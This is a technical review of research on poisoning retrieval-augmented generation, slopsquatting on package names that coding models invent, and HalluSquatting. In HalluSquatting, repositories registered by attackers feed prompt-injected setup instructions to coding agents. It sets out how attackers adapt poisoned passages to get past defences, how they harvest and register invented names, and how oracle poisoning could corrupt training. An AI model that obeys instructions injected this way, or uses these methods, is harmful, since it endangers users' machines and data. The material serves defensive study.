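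The scoring method can reverse the ranking of two defences. On Natural Questions with one poisoned passage, string matching put RobustRAG's keyword method slightly ahead of TrustRAG, with 42 target answers for RobustRAG and 46 for TrustRAG. The judge put TrustRAG ahead, with 7 endorsements of the target to RobustRAG's 20. String matching also produces false positives when there is no attack. The target appeared in 17 of the 100 undefended HotpotQA answers from clean retrieval, and Edemacu and colleagues measured 31% on HotpotQA with Llama 3 and a clean corpus.

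The cautious instruction did harm under both methods. It raised endorsement from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. Such a line is easy to add to a prompt, so developers may well add it without testing, but this result is a good reason to test it first.

A defence's effect on clean answers needs to be measured separately, because a defence can score well on a common measure of the effect of poisoning by making clean answers worse. Dahal and Xiong show that this measure gives $N + H$, where $N$ is the net reduction in target answers and $H$ is the increase in target answers that the defence causes on clean retrieval. On HotpotQA with one poisoned passage, TrustRAG scored 12 even though its net reduction was zero, because it raised target answers on clean retrieval from 17 to 29, as counted by string matching.

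With five poisoned passages, TrustRAG did better by either measure. On HotpotQA, target answers found by string matching fell from 96 to 32, and endorsements fell from 77 to 9. RobustRAG's keyword method still left 58 endorsements, as expected from its theory when the attacker supplies every passage.

Detectors based on retrieval scores showed the opposite pattern. One measures the gap between scores and makes the system decline to answer if the gap is unusually large. Dahal and Xiong set its threshold to give about 1% false alarms on clean questions. On HotpotQA it caught 59 of the 60 target answers with one poisoned passage, but none of the 96 with five. A single poisoned passage scores well above the genuine ones, but five fill the results and all score highly, so no gap remains. On Natural Questions the detector caught 32 of 64 with one poisoned passage and 1 of 92 with five. The drop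 was similarly steep with Mistral 7B as the answering model.

Removing only some of the poisoned passages may not be enough either. In all 96 HotpotQA cases with five poisoned passages, at least one of the five could produce the target answer on its own. If a filter removes four of them, the attack could still work if few genuine passages remain to contradict the fifth.

These experiments are small. TrustRAG's net reduction of zero on HotpotQA has a 95% confidence interval of −12 to +13 percentage points, which is consistent with either a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. Groups of ten questions also shared poisoned passages, so the sample is less informative than 100 independent questions. Llama 3 8B dates from 2024, and Dahal and Xiong repeated some of the attacks, but not the full tests of the defences, on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They also adapted parts of TrustRAG and RobustRAG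 instead of reproducing them exactly.

In a blind check of 100 answers, human readers agreed with the judge on 64 of the 69 endorsement labels where it gave a definite yes or no, but it returned "uncertain" for another 26. The judge was much less useful for measuring whether TrustRAG answered clean questions correctly, returning "uncertain" for 147 of 200 answers on HotpotQA. The study therefore does not resolve whether TrustRAG loses useful answers in exchange for its lower endorsement rate.

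Such results can easily go wrong. Dahal and Xiong caught a mistake in an early version of their software, which saved only the first line of each final answer from RobustRAG's keyword method. With five poisoned passages on HotpotQA, that version found 26 target answers, while the complete answers contained 91.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of these studies use attacks that were not designed with the defence in mind. GuardRAG and ShieldRAG are exceptions. Jiao and colleagues let an attacker use GuardRAG's feedback to choose, from 15 candidates, five passages that would not cluster tightly. This attack succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% against an undefended system. A simpler attack, which only split the five passages into groups of three and two, succeeded 6% of the time.

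Wei and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite poisoned documents up to ten times per question to get them past ShieldRAG's word-overlap filter. The average number of poisoned documents that passed rose from 1.1 to 2.3 per question, and attack success on HotpotQA rose from 20% to 27%. The researchers did not adapt the attack to the second search or the final check.

Both defences kept much of their benefit, but the attacks were limited and used only one question set, so the results show the minimum a determined attacker could achieve. RobustRAG's guarantee covers adaptive attackers who control few enough passages. There is no comparable test for FilterRAG or RAGuard. RAGPart was tested against an attack that scattered its added words through the document, which comes closer, but nobody optimised that attack against RAGPart.

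An attacker can also adapt by changing how many documents they insert. The score-gap detector fails when the attacker inserts five. GuardRAG deletes only clusters of three or more, so a single convincing text like AuthChain's would usually remain, and GuardRAG might delete the genuine passages that contradict it.

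## How often coding models invent package names

When a coding model invents a package name, an attacker can register that name. Unlike corpus poisoning, this doesn't require the attacker to write a falsehood and get it in front of the model. The attack's usefulness depends on how often models invent names and how predictably they repeat them.

### From an invented name to running code

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) divides slopsquatting into six steps. The attacker (1) collects invented package names from one or more models and (2) registers them with malicious packages. Later, (3) a developer asks the same or a related model for code, (4) the answer refers to one of the names, (5) the installer fetches the attacker's package, and (6) the package's code runs.

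The attacker never contacts the developer or tampers with the model. Anyone with an email address can upload a package, and neither registry reviews first uploads. Uploading is free, so the main cost is the search for names. Churilov's search collected about 200,000 answers from five models and cost an estimated $1,160 in fees to the model providers.

The word "slopsquatting" dates from April 2025. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), Seth Larson suggested the term in a conversation about registries' logs of failed lookups. Those logs could show which nonexistent packages developers were trying to install, and therefore which names would be most useful to an attacker.

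Two older attacks also get people to install the wrong package. In typosquatting, the attacker registers a name one or two characters away from a popular package's name and waits for somebody to mistype it. In dependency confusion, the attacker registers the name of a company's private package on a public registry, and the company's installer may fetch the public package instead. In both cases the victim wants a package that exists, so the attacker can start from a list of popular packages or a leaked list of internal ones. A slopsquatter has to find invented names in a model's output. Slopsquatting overlaps with typosquatting, though, because some invented names are one character away from real ones.

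### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models, three from OpenAI's GPT series and 13 open ones. About half of their prompts came from the programming site Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code.

Code alone doesn't reliably show which packages it needs, so the researchers collected any install commands and asked each model twice for a list of packages, once with the code it had written and once with the original task. They compared the answers with the registries' full lists of names from January 2024.

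The models mentioned packages 2.23 million times. In 440,445 of those mentions (19.7%), the package did not exist, and the models invented 205,474 different names. The average rate of invented packages was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript, and CodeLlama 7B had the highest, 26.12% and 35.71%. The often-quoted 19.7% therefore mostly reflects open models from 2023 and early 2024, many of them small.

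Klappholz reports in *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages* that earlier tests by Bar Lanyado produced far higher rates, from 22.2% for the best model to 64.5% for Gemini. Spracklen and colleagues measured rates of 4–6% in Python for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both of which Lanyado had also tested. The wide gap suggests that the rate depends heavily on which questions the researcher asks.

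Nearly all the package mentions came from lists that models gave on request. Of GPT-4 Turbo's 76,313 Python package mentions, only 1,381 were in install commands. The rate of invented names in those commands was almost the same (3.77%), but for some other models it was very different.

### Repetition and resemblance to real names

A package name that a model invents only once is nearly useless to an attacker. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten reruns for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%, so most names were either very stable or one-off errors. An attacker can easily tell which are stable by rerunning the prompt.

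Some of that stability may come from the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. In the main experiment, the researchers asked for package lists at a temperature of 0.01, where a model gives almost the same answer every time. If the reruns used the same setting, they would overstate how often a name recurs in ordinary use.

Raising the temperature made all four models tested invent package names more often. For OpenAI's models, the rate rose slightly between 0 and 1, where most products operate, and steeply after that. At the maximum of 2, it reached 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and 8.9% for GPT-4. At their highest settings, the open models produced more invented package names than real ones. But restricting the models to their more likely tokens did not lower the rate. An invented name is often the model's most probable answer, so the model can still produce it when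 sampling is less random.

The researchers counted the single-character edits between each invented name and the closest real package to see whether the names were near-misspellings. Of 76,489 invented Python names, 13.4% were one or two edits away, 37.9% were three to five, and 48.6% were six or more. A registry rule against names that closely resemble existing ones would miss most of these. The 38% of names that *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* describes as similar to real ones seem to be the middle group, which Spracklen and colleagues describe as sharing a root word but differing significantly.

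The 16 models rarely invented the same package names. Of the distinct names, 81% appeared in no more than one model's output, even though several of the models came from the same families. These results suggest that an attacker would have needed a separate list of names for each model.

### The same prompts in 2026

In April 2026, Churilov gave five newer models the same prompts and collected one answer per prompt, 199,840 in all. The figures below come from the paper's fourth version, published in November 2026, which replaces all the numbers in earlier versions.

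For that version, Churilov looked up every candidate name in the live registries. A name counted as absent only if two lookup methods failed to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If a package was found, its creation date showed whether it already existed when the model named it.

The paper reports two rates. The mention rate, the measure Spracklen and colleagues used, is the share of package mentions that are invented. The generation rate is the share of all answers that contain at least one invented name. The last column of the table, calculated from Churilov's figures, excludes answers that contained no usable code.

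| Model | Answers without usable code | Mention rate | Generation rate | Generation rate, answers with code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.27% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.77% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.97% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.51% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the worst mention rate but the best generation rate. The rankings differ mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts. Churilov calls these answers refusals, but they include empty replies and replies of "none", which can be reasonable because some Stack Overflow questions don't need code. These answers mention no packages, so they don't affect the mention rate, but they lower the generation rate by adding to its denominator. Without them, GPT-5.4-mini's generation rate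 rises from 2.15% to about 3.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest rate.

Even then, GPT-5.4-mini stays below Claude Sonnet 4.6, because it names fewer packages per answer and so has fewer chances to get one wrong. Its 982 invented mentions were 5.02% of the total, which implies about 19,600 mentions, or 0.7 for each answer with code. The same calculation gives 1.1 for Sonnet.

The mention rate is better for comparing how error-prone models are, and the generation rate is closer to what a developer experiences. Depending on the model, 3.85–5.88% of Python answers contained an invented name, compared with 0.59–1.11% of JavaScript answers.

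Churilov concludes that the best models of 2026 are level with the best commercial model of 2024, setting Haiku's 3.63% beside GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%. But the 3.59% covers only Python, and Haiku's figure covers both languages. Comparing each language separately gives a clearer picture:

| Mention rate | GPT models, 2024 | Five models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.59–5.76% | 4.38–5.95% |
| JavaScript | 4.00–8.65% | 1.67–2.93% |

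In 2024 every model tested in both languages invented package names more often in JavaScript than in Python, but in 2026 all five models did so more often in Python. The reversal seems to come from the JavaScript rates falling sharply while the Python rates barely changed. Some of the difference may be due to method, since Churilov took names from import statements and install commands in the code instead of asking the models for lists.

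The gap between open and commercial models has closed for the most capable models. DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights anyone can download, has a rate of 4.80%, which is within the range of the commercial models. It is also far larger than most of the open models in the 2024 test, so its result is weak evidence about the small models that people run on their own computers.

### Correct code counted as an error

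Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported mention rates of 4.62–6.10% and 127 names that all five models invented, 53 of which an outsider could register. Many reports still quote these figures. *Slopsquatting Is Not Over* (2026), an article on a security company's website, repeats the 127 and the 53. Version 4 of the paper lowers the rates by about a fifth and the 127 to 104, but gives no new estimate of how many names an outsider could register.

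The largest correction concerns import names. In Python, the name in an import statement can differ from the name of the package that supplies it. For example, a developer installs the image-processing package `scikit-image` but writes `import skimage` in the code. Earlier versions looked up import names as if they were package names. When no package had that name, they counted the import as an invented package even though the code was correct.

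Churilov's correction reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's count of invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 were names of packages that already existed, 44 were names that no registry would accept, 11 were impossible to classify, and one was a spelling variant. The correction is probably incomplete, because the list Churilov used to match imports to packages covers only about 1,157 common names.

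Import names can still cause harm. If a script fails because a package is missing, a developer or agent may try to install the import name and will get whatever somebody has registered under that name. Churilov therefore kept an import name in the count if a model had used it at least once in an install command.

A similar mistake is to count modules such as `os` and `json`, which come with Python and don't need installing, as nonexistent packages. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that this raised the measured rates for Python by as much as 9.4 percentage points, and they argue that earlier studies made this mistake. Churilov checked for it in results obtained with Spracklen and colleagues' package lists and found no cases, so the 2024 figures may not need the same correction.

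### Names that several models invent

The five models together invented 2,282 different package names, and all five produced 104 of them (88 Python and 16 JavaScript). These 104 are less than 5% of the distinct names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%. An attacker who could register all 104 would therefore cover a large share of the errors made by models from four companies.

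Some of these names are unavailable to attackers. Four of the JavaScript names are in a scope that belongs to the organisation behind the Ember framework, so nobody else can publish under them. PyPI's list of prohibited names blocks some of the Python ones. Fifty-four of the 104 names are one edit away from the name of a registered package, so the names that models share look more like misspellings than the 2024 names did. That comparison is loose because the registries have grown, which makes a random string more likely to resemble a real name.

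Churilov measured the overlap between each pair of models by dividing the number of package names both invented by the number at least one of them invented. The average was 0.22. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest overlap, at 0.34 (344 of 1,005 names). The two Claude models had nearly the lowest, at 0.18, although they come from the same company.

### Small models and other languages

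Small open models still invent package names at rates similar to those of 2024. Djire and colleagues tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, most of them released in 2024 or earlier. They asked each model to recommend packages for 4,000 tasks, 1,000 each in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust, and repeated the test three times. The share of recommended packages that did not exist ranged from 16.1% for Mistral 7B to 47.9% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

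Within each family, the larger model invented package names much less often. The rate fell from 39.2% for the smaller DeepSeek-Coder model to 20.9% for the larger one, from 38.2% to 18.4% for Gemma 3, and from 47.9% to 27.6% for Qwen 2.5. All six models have under 7 billion parameters.

The reported rate also depends on how researchers average the results. If one answer lists two real packages and another lists 20, of which 18 are invented, 82% of all the names are invented, but the average of the two answers' rates is 45%. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B on Rust, 63.1% of all names were invented, but the average per prompt was 39.8%, because its longer lists had a higher share of invented names.

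Djire and colleagues also put made-up package names into the prompts, which raised rates by up to 45 percentage points. The rates reached 81–95% in Ruby. A user can unknowingly do the same by misremembering a name or copying one from a bad tutorial.

In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) found that wording had a similar effect on Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote 300 Python prompts, including 105 designed as bait to provoke invented names, and gave the model a second try whenever their detector flagged a package. Depending on the type of task, the model still failed on 0–10% of routine requests and 40–73% of bait prompts. A larger Llama model, tested on 85 of the failed prompts, also failed on 71 of them. Bait prompts steer every model towards the same answer, which is why this result seems to contradict the 2024 finding that models rarely invent the same names.

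In the same study, the detector flagged 21.7% of all package names. About half of the flagged names were registered on PyPI, and Raj and Sahu describe these as squats or low-quality lookalikes. Many of these flags are probably due to the import-name problem again. Six of the registered names, including `skimage` and `pil`, are what developers write to import well-known packages, and they account for 54 of the 90 flags. About 11% of all package names didn't exist at all.

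Rates for other languages are harder to interpret. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, asked six models, including GPT-5, for Rust code and checked every reference to a crate, which is Rust's term for a package. They classified 22.2% of the references as invented, with rates ranging from 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.9% for Claude 4 Opus. These figures are several times higher than the 2026 rates for Python, but they don't measure the same risk. The researchers counted 45% of the errors as references to parts of Rust's standard library as if they were separate crates. And a reference in Rust code downloads nothing until somebody adds the crate to the project's configuration file.

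The Rust count may also contain extraction errors. Five of the ten most frequent "invented" names are ordinary Rust types with a stray "t" in front, which looks like software misreading a tab character. Zheng and colleagues found no clear effect of model size or temperature, unlike the studies of other languages. Extraction errors would help explain this difference, because they would not depend much on the model.

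Go packages have addresses that usually point to a code repository, rather than names claimed in a single registry. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025), which examines install commands written by Qwen models, therefore counts a Go package as invented if its address can't be reached. That test would also count a real package as invented if its host was temporarily offline.

### Why models invent names

No experiment has established why models invent package names, but measurements narrow the possible causes. Random sampling can't be the whole explanation, since many names recur in every rerun and still appear when the model always picks likely tokens. Deleted packages explained almost none of the invented names in 2024, when Spracklen and colleagues found that only 133 (0.17%) had once existed on PyPI. Confusion between languages explained more, as 8.7% of the invented Python names were real JavaScript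 packages.

Churilov suggests two reasons why different companies' models produce the same wrong names. The first is that tutorials and forum posts often call a package by its import name or a nickname, and the companies train on much of the same public text. The second is that models extend naming conventions too far. For example, Ember's documentation uses names such as `@ember/service` for modules inside its main package, and models treat them as packages to install. Both explanations fit the higher rate in Python, where package and import names often differ. Neither has been tested directly. One test would be to search training data for the 104 shared names and see whether people had written them first.

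Models probably also invent more package names when the subject is obscure. In 2024 every model invented Python package names more often for questions and packages that had become popular within the previous year, and Spracklen and colleagues attributed this partly to the training cutoff. The same prompts still gave higher rates in 2026 (3.10% against 2.28% for Stack Overflow questions), when the subjects were at least two years old, which a training cutoff can't easily explain. There may be less text about these packages for a model to learn from.

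### Agents and newer models

All of these rates come from models that answered from memory. A coding agent can search the web, query the registry, or run its code and read the error message, any of which could expose an invented name before it reaches a user. With the same abilities, it could also install a package under that name without a person checking. Churilov excluded agents from the study and acknowledged that retrieval could eliminate the errors.

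Coding agents can introduce an invented package name when they add a new package to a project. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that agents added one to the project's list of requirements in only 1.3% of the pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) it studied, and in 2.8% of those for Python. This suggests that agents working on established projects mostly use packages the project already has. But a pull request contains only the finished change, so these figures would miss any package the agent installed and then discarded. They also don't cover agents that start new projects or write throwaway scripts, which would require installing more packages.

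There is no comparable measurement for the frontier models released since April 2026. The settings may also have affected the results for the five models Churilov tested. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning to save money, and ran both Claude models without extended thinking. More reasoning might catch some invented names, but Churilov didn't test this.

Spracklen and colleagues released the prompts in January 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training, which would make the measured rates too low. Churilov used only these prompts to keep the comparison with 2024 exact. The software that extracted names also skipped requirements files and several popular installers, so it missed some invented names. Because the 2026 data include only one answer per prompt, they can't show whether current models still repeat the same name every time, which is what an attacker would most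 need to know.

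## Experiments in preventing invented packages

Spracklen and colleagues rejected the obvious defence against invented packages, looking up each name in the registry, because it stops working once an attacker registers the name. Until then, trying to install the package would fail anyway, so on its own the check mostly prevents failed installs.

The wrong package can also pass a lookup with no attacker involved. Developers who use `tabula-py`, which extracts tables from PDF files, write `import tabula`. If a model or a developer then tries to install `tabula`, the lookup succeeds because PyPI has a different package under that name. Raj and Sahu recorded this name four times in code from Llama models, and it passed the lookup each time.

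### Checking the package's record as well

A stricter check also examines what the registry records about a package. Raj and Sahu's detector first looks up the name. If the package exists, a classifier scores it on ten features, eight taken from the name and two from the package's metadata: how many maintainers it lists and whether it links to GitHub. The two metadata features supplied 82% of the classifier's signal. A hand-written rule that accepts any package with a listed maintainer or a GitHub link did just as well, with an average F1 score of 0.99 against 0.98. (F1 combines missed detections and false alarms into one score between 0 and 1.)

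Those scores come from test sets with only 2 to 12 invented names per model, and for two of the seven models the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 1. An attacker could probably satisfy the rule by adding a GitHub link to the package's page, but Raj and Sahu did not test this.

In a test with 300 prompts, 186 answers passed the detector at the first attempt, and 228 (76%) had passed after retries, first with the same model and then with a larger one. The 76% is not an independent measure of safety, because it relies on the detector's own results. The detector also flags import names such as `skimage`, so some correct code counted as a failure.

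*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) describes a detector that gives each flagged name a probability instead of a yes or no. A name missing from PyPI gets about 98%. A package first published in the previous 180 days gets 25–40% if it also has only one release, no named author or almost no description.

One experiment tested a detector for invented package names on 1,734 answers from six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Invented names appeared in none of the 1,134 answers to ordinary prompts, but in 244 of the 600 answers to prompts that asked for obscure or made-up libraries. Using registry lookups alone, the detector found 88.1% of those 244 answers, and 95.6% of its flags were correct. With metadata rules added, it still found 88.1%, but only 91.5% of its flags were correct. A plain lookup would have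 scored 100% on both measures, because the experiment used the same lookup to decide which names were invented.

The metadata rules added ten flags, all for two packages registered 65 and 156 days earlier. Both packages existed, so all ten flags counted as false alarms. Hillah and colleagues do not claim that either package is malicious, and both may be legitimate new projects. The test therefore can't show whether metadata separates slopsquats from ordinary young packages. The detector gave these flags a probability of 30%, so a build system set to block at 50% would have let both packages through.

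### Retrieval, self-checking and fine-tuning

The 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues also tried to make models invent fewer names in the first place. It used two small open models, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B, which had been among the best and worst in its main experiment. There were three methods:

- **Retrieval** added five statements to the prompt, each naming a real package and a question it could help with. They came from a database covering the 20,000 most popular PyPI packages.
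- **Self-checking** asked the model whether the packages it had named were valid. If the model said no, it answered again without them, up to five times.
- **Fine-tuning** retrained the model on 560,000 earlier responses, after the researchers had removed those with invented packages.

| Share of package mentions that were invented | DeepSeek | CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 16.14% | 26.28% |
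| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-checking | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Self-checking barely helped CodeLlama because that model tended to classify any package as valid. Fine-tuning worked best, but it lowered both models' scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. DeepSeek's score fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%.

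*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports different HumanEval scores for the same fine-tuned models, but the losses are also large. DeepSeek fell from 72.6% to 45.7% and CodeLlama from 18.3% to 4.3%. The fine-tuned models also often failed to follow the output format that one test required. Few developers would accept that much damage to a coding model in exchange for fewer invented package names.

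Retrieval and self-checking don't change the model's weights, but they can reduce errors by making the model recommend fewer packages. When Liu and colleagues combined the two on CodeLlama, the share of recommended packages that were invented fell from 6.3% to 1.3%, while the total number of packages it recommended fell from 1,004 to 231.

### Seven defences compared

Djire and colleagues compared retrieval, self-checking and five ways of choosing tokens on 32 combinations of eight small models and four programming languages. Greedy decoding, the simplest of the five, always takes the most probable token. The other four adjust the model's probabilities using a second model or the model's own earlier layers.

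With no defence, an average of 29.7% of recommended packages were invented across the 32 combinations. Retrieval reduced the average to 18.1%, and greedy decoding and self-checking each reduced it to 25.6%. DoLa, one of the more elaborate methods, raised it to 38.0%.

Retrieval had the lowest rate in 19 of the 32 combinations, but in JavaScript it raised the rate for seven of the eight models. Gemma 3 1B's rate rose from 33.7% to 60.9%. Djire and colleagues suspect that the index of npm packages or the retrieval settings caused the increase. A company that adds retrieval needs to test it separately for each language it uses.

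They also measured whether the recommended packages suited the task, mainly by comparing package descriptions. Greedy decoding gave the best balance between fewer invented packages and useful recommendations, though this comparison appears to leave out retrieval.

When the prompts contained made-up package names, either retrieval or self-checking had the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations, but the size of the reduction varied widely. For Gemma 3 4B, retrieval cut the rate from 77.2% to 11.4% in Python, while the best defence in Ruby, self-checking, cut it only from 90.2% to 69.8%. The five token-choosing methods were unreliable here. None of them checks whether a package exists, and a made-up name in the prompt makes the same name a likely continuation.

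### Allowing only listed names

PackMonitor, the system that Liu and colleagues built, prevents a model from writing an unlisted name at all. It uses constrained decoding, in which software removes some of the model's options before it picks each token. The process runs as follows:

1. Before the model is used, software turns a list of 706,618 PyPI package names into a map of which characters can follow which. Building the map takes about four seconds, and the system saves it for reuse.
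2. While the model writes, a parser follows the text and waits for a `pip install` command inside a code block. It leaves explanations and ordinary code alone.
3. When a package name begins, the software finds every token that would keep the text on course for at least one listed name.
4. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, and the model picks from the rest.
5. The model can end the name only when the text so far is a complete listed name.

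If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens and $P(v)$ is the model's original probability for token $v$, the new probability of an allowed token is

$$P'(v) = \frac{P(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} P(u)}$$

Suppose the list contains only `numpy`, `pandas` and `pillow`, and the model has written `p`. It gives `andas` a probability of 30%, `illow` 10%, and tokens that lead to no listed name a total of 60%. After the software removes those tokens and rescales the rest, `andas` has a probability of 75% and `illow` 25%.

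Liu and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all released in 2023 or 2024. Without a defence, 3.3–8.4% of the packages the models recommended were invented. With PackMonitor, the rate was zero for every model. Answers took 7–28% longer, an increase of 0.06–0.58 seconds. HumanEval scores did not change, but that test could hardly have detected a problem, because its tasks ask for short functions and PackMonitor acts only on install commands.

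PackMonitor's result of zero invented names follows from its design, because the same list is used to restrict the model and to determine which names count as invented. The result applies only to names after `pip install` in chat answers. Liu and colleagues did not test requirements files, container configurations or coding agents, and PackMonitor would not block an invented name in an import statement. It also does not prevent slopsquatting once an attacker has registered a name, because PyPI's index then includes that name and PackMonitor allows it.

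The restriction may also replace an invented name with a real but unsuitable one. A model that starts to write a nonexistent name has to finish with a listed name that begins the same way, even if no listed package does the job. CodeLlama recommended 1,514 packages with PackMonitor and 1,004 without it, but Liu and colleagues did not measure how many suited the task. Constrained decoding also requires control over how the model picks tokens, so developers who use a hosted model usually depend on the provider to add it.

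### Training against the registry

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, returned to retraining with a method that targets only the package names. The model first answers a set of coding prompts and lists the packages it would use. Software looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's index, then sorts the tokens of the answer into names that exist, names that do not, and everything else. Training minimises

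$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{retain}\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}^{retain} + \lambda_{forget}\,\mathcal{L}_{NPO}^{forget} + \lambda_{reg}\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}^{reg}$$

The first term makes existing names more likely, the second makes nonexistent names less likely, and the third keeps the surrounding text close to what the model wrote before. The weights $\lambda$ were 1, 1.25 and 1. An early version without the third term made the model much worse at coding. When a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and the cycle continues.

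The share of invented packages fell from 21.23% to 2.56% for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, and from 27.75% to 6.13% for one with 16 billion. Removing either of the first two terms raised the smaller model's share to about 12%. The smaller model's average score on four coding tests rose slightly, from 67.0% to 68.6%, while the larger model's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. Fine-tuning in 2024 had reduced coding scores much more.

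However, the test used only rewordings of the 20 training prompts, two for each. The researchers had chosen those 20 because they produced many invented package names. The improvement therefore holds when the prompts are reworded, but it may not carry over to new tasks.

An existing name can also be a poor recommendation. In one example, the model recommended `uvicorn` and `wsgiref` after training, instead of two invented names. `wsgiref` comes with Python, so nobody needs to install it.

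Attackers can also corrupt the training because it relies on the registry. If an attacker registers an invented name before the software copies the index, the lookup finds it. The name's tokens then move from the second term of the formula to the first, and training makes the model more likely to recommend the attacker's package. Churilov calls this oracle poisoning and attributes the point to Spracklen and colleagues' 2026 paper.

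Only about 1% of the invented names in Churilov's data gained a package within six months, so nearly all labels based on the registry would be right. But an attacker would choose the names that models repeat most, and a few wrong labels on those could have a disproportionate effect. The 2024 fine-tuning has the same weakness, because it also used the registry to decide which responses to keep.

An older copy of the package index would leave out recent slopsquats, but training on it would teach the model to avoid every legitimate package published since. A list of reviewed packages would be safer, but the model would also learn to avoid good packages that nobody had reviewed.

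### Controls at installation

A company can also limit what its installer accepts, regardless of what the model suggests. The experiments above are relevant to some of these controls, but the argument for most of them is based on how installers and registries work.

An allowlist names the packages that staff have approved, and the installer refuses everything else. This stops a slopsquatted package unless somebody approves it by mistake. PackMonitor accepts custom lists, and its results confirm that software can restrict a model to the packages on a list. They don't test whether reviewers can keep bad packages off the list. Spracklen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a list of known good packages would work better than an existence check, but called it blunt and reactive because somebody has to keep verifying and updating it. That is manageable for an assistant that only makes charts, which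 might need a few dozen packages, but much harder for a research team that tries new software every week.

A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a fingerprint of its files. Later installs must match it, so a colleague or a build server can't receive something different under the same name. But slopsquatting happens when someone adds a new package, and the lockfile then records the attacker's files. Requiring a person to approve each addition helps. Coding agents seldom add packages to established projects, so there would be few additions to review there.

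A minimum-age rule makes the installer refuse anything published recently, such as in the last 14 days, to give people time to discover malware. This works well against attacks on popular packages, which many people download and inspect at once. But a slopsquatter can register a name and wait out the limit, and a package with few users may attract little attention in the meantime. The two young packages that Hillah and colleagues' detector flagged were both more than two months old, so a 14-day rule would have accepted them. A 180-day rule would have refused both, but also every legitimate package less than 180 days old.

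npm now blocks install scripts by default for a project's dependencies, but a slopsquatted package's code still runs once a program imports it. A person or a scanner can inspect the files before then, unless an agent installs the package and runs the code in one step.

A sandbox is an isolated environment with few files, no stored credentials and restricted network access. It limits what a malicious package can reach, but doesn't stop anyone from installing one. The charting assistant still has to give its script the expense spreadsheets, so a malicious package could read them. If the sandbox can contact only the package registry during installation and nothing afterwards, the package would have trouble sending the data anywhere. That protection ends if an employee runs the same script on her own laptop.

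## Tests of invented names against coding agents and assistants

An invented package name does no harm until somebody installs the package, but an agent can install it on its own. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this on real products using repositories and skills, which users often request by a short name. A repository holds a project's files on the hosting site GitHub. A skill is an add-on containing written instructions, and sometimes code, that an agent loads to handle a new kind of task. When the user gives the short name, the model guesses the full address and the agent fetches whatever is there. An attacker can register likely guesses in advance, which the researchers call HalluSquatting.

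Unlike installing a package, downloading a repository normally runs no code. The danger is in the repository's text. The agent reads the project's introduction to learn how to set it up, and any instructions there enter the prompt while the agent has a shell and the user's permissions. This is prompt injection, but the attacker doesn't need to email the victim or edit the victim's wiki. Blocking install scripts doesn't prevent it, since the agent can follow the instructions without installing a package. An attacker who registers one invented name can reach every user whose agent guesses that name, which is why the paper's title refers to botnets (networks of hijacked computers). The researchers attacked only their own machines and didn't build a botnet.

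### Guessing a repository's owner

A GitHub address consists of an owner and a repository name. People tend to remember only the repository name, so when they ask an agent to clone a project (download a copy), the model has to supply the owner. Spira and colleagues chose 16 repositories: ten trending ones created in 2025, five famous ones from 2013–2018, and one more trending project for the full attack. They asked each of six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for a clone command 100 times per repository, without any tools.

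The models gave the wrong owner 92% of the time for the ten recent repositories and 0.9% of the time for the old ones. The paper's abstract gives 85% as the highest rate for repositories, while its introduction gives 100%. The detailed results support 100%, since in 53 of the 60 pairings of a recent repository with a model, the model never named the right owner. Models got a recent repository right only when it was older than their training cutoff. Newer models may well know these ten, but they will have the same difficulty with repositories that become popular after their own cutoff.

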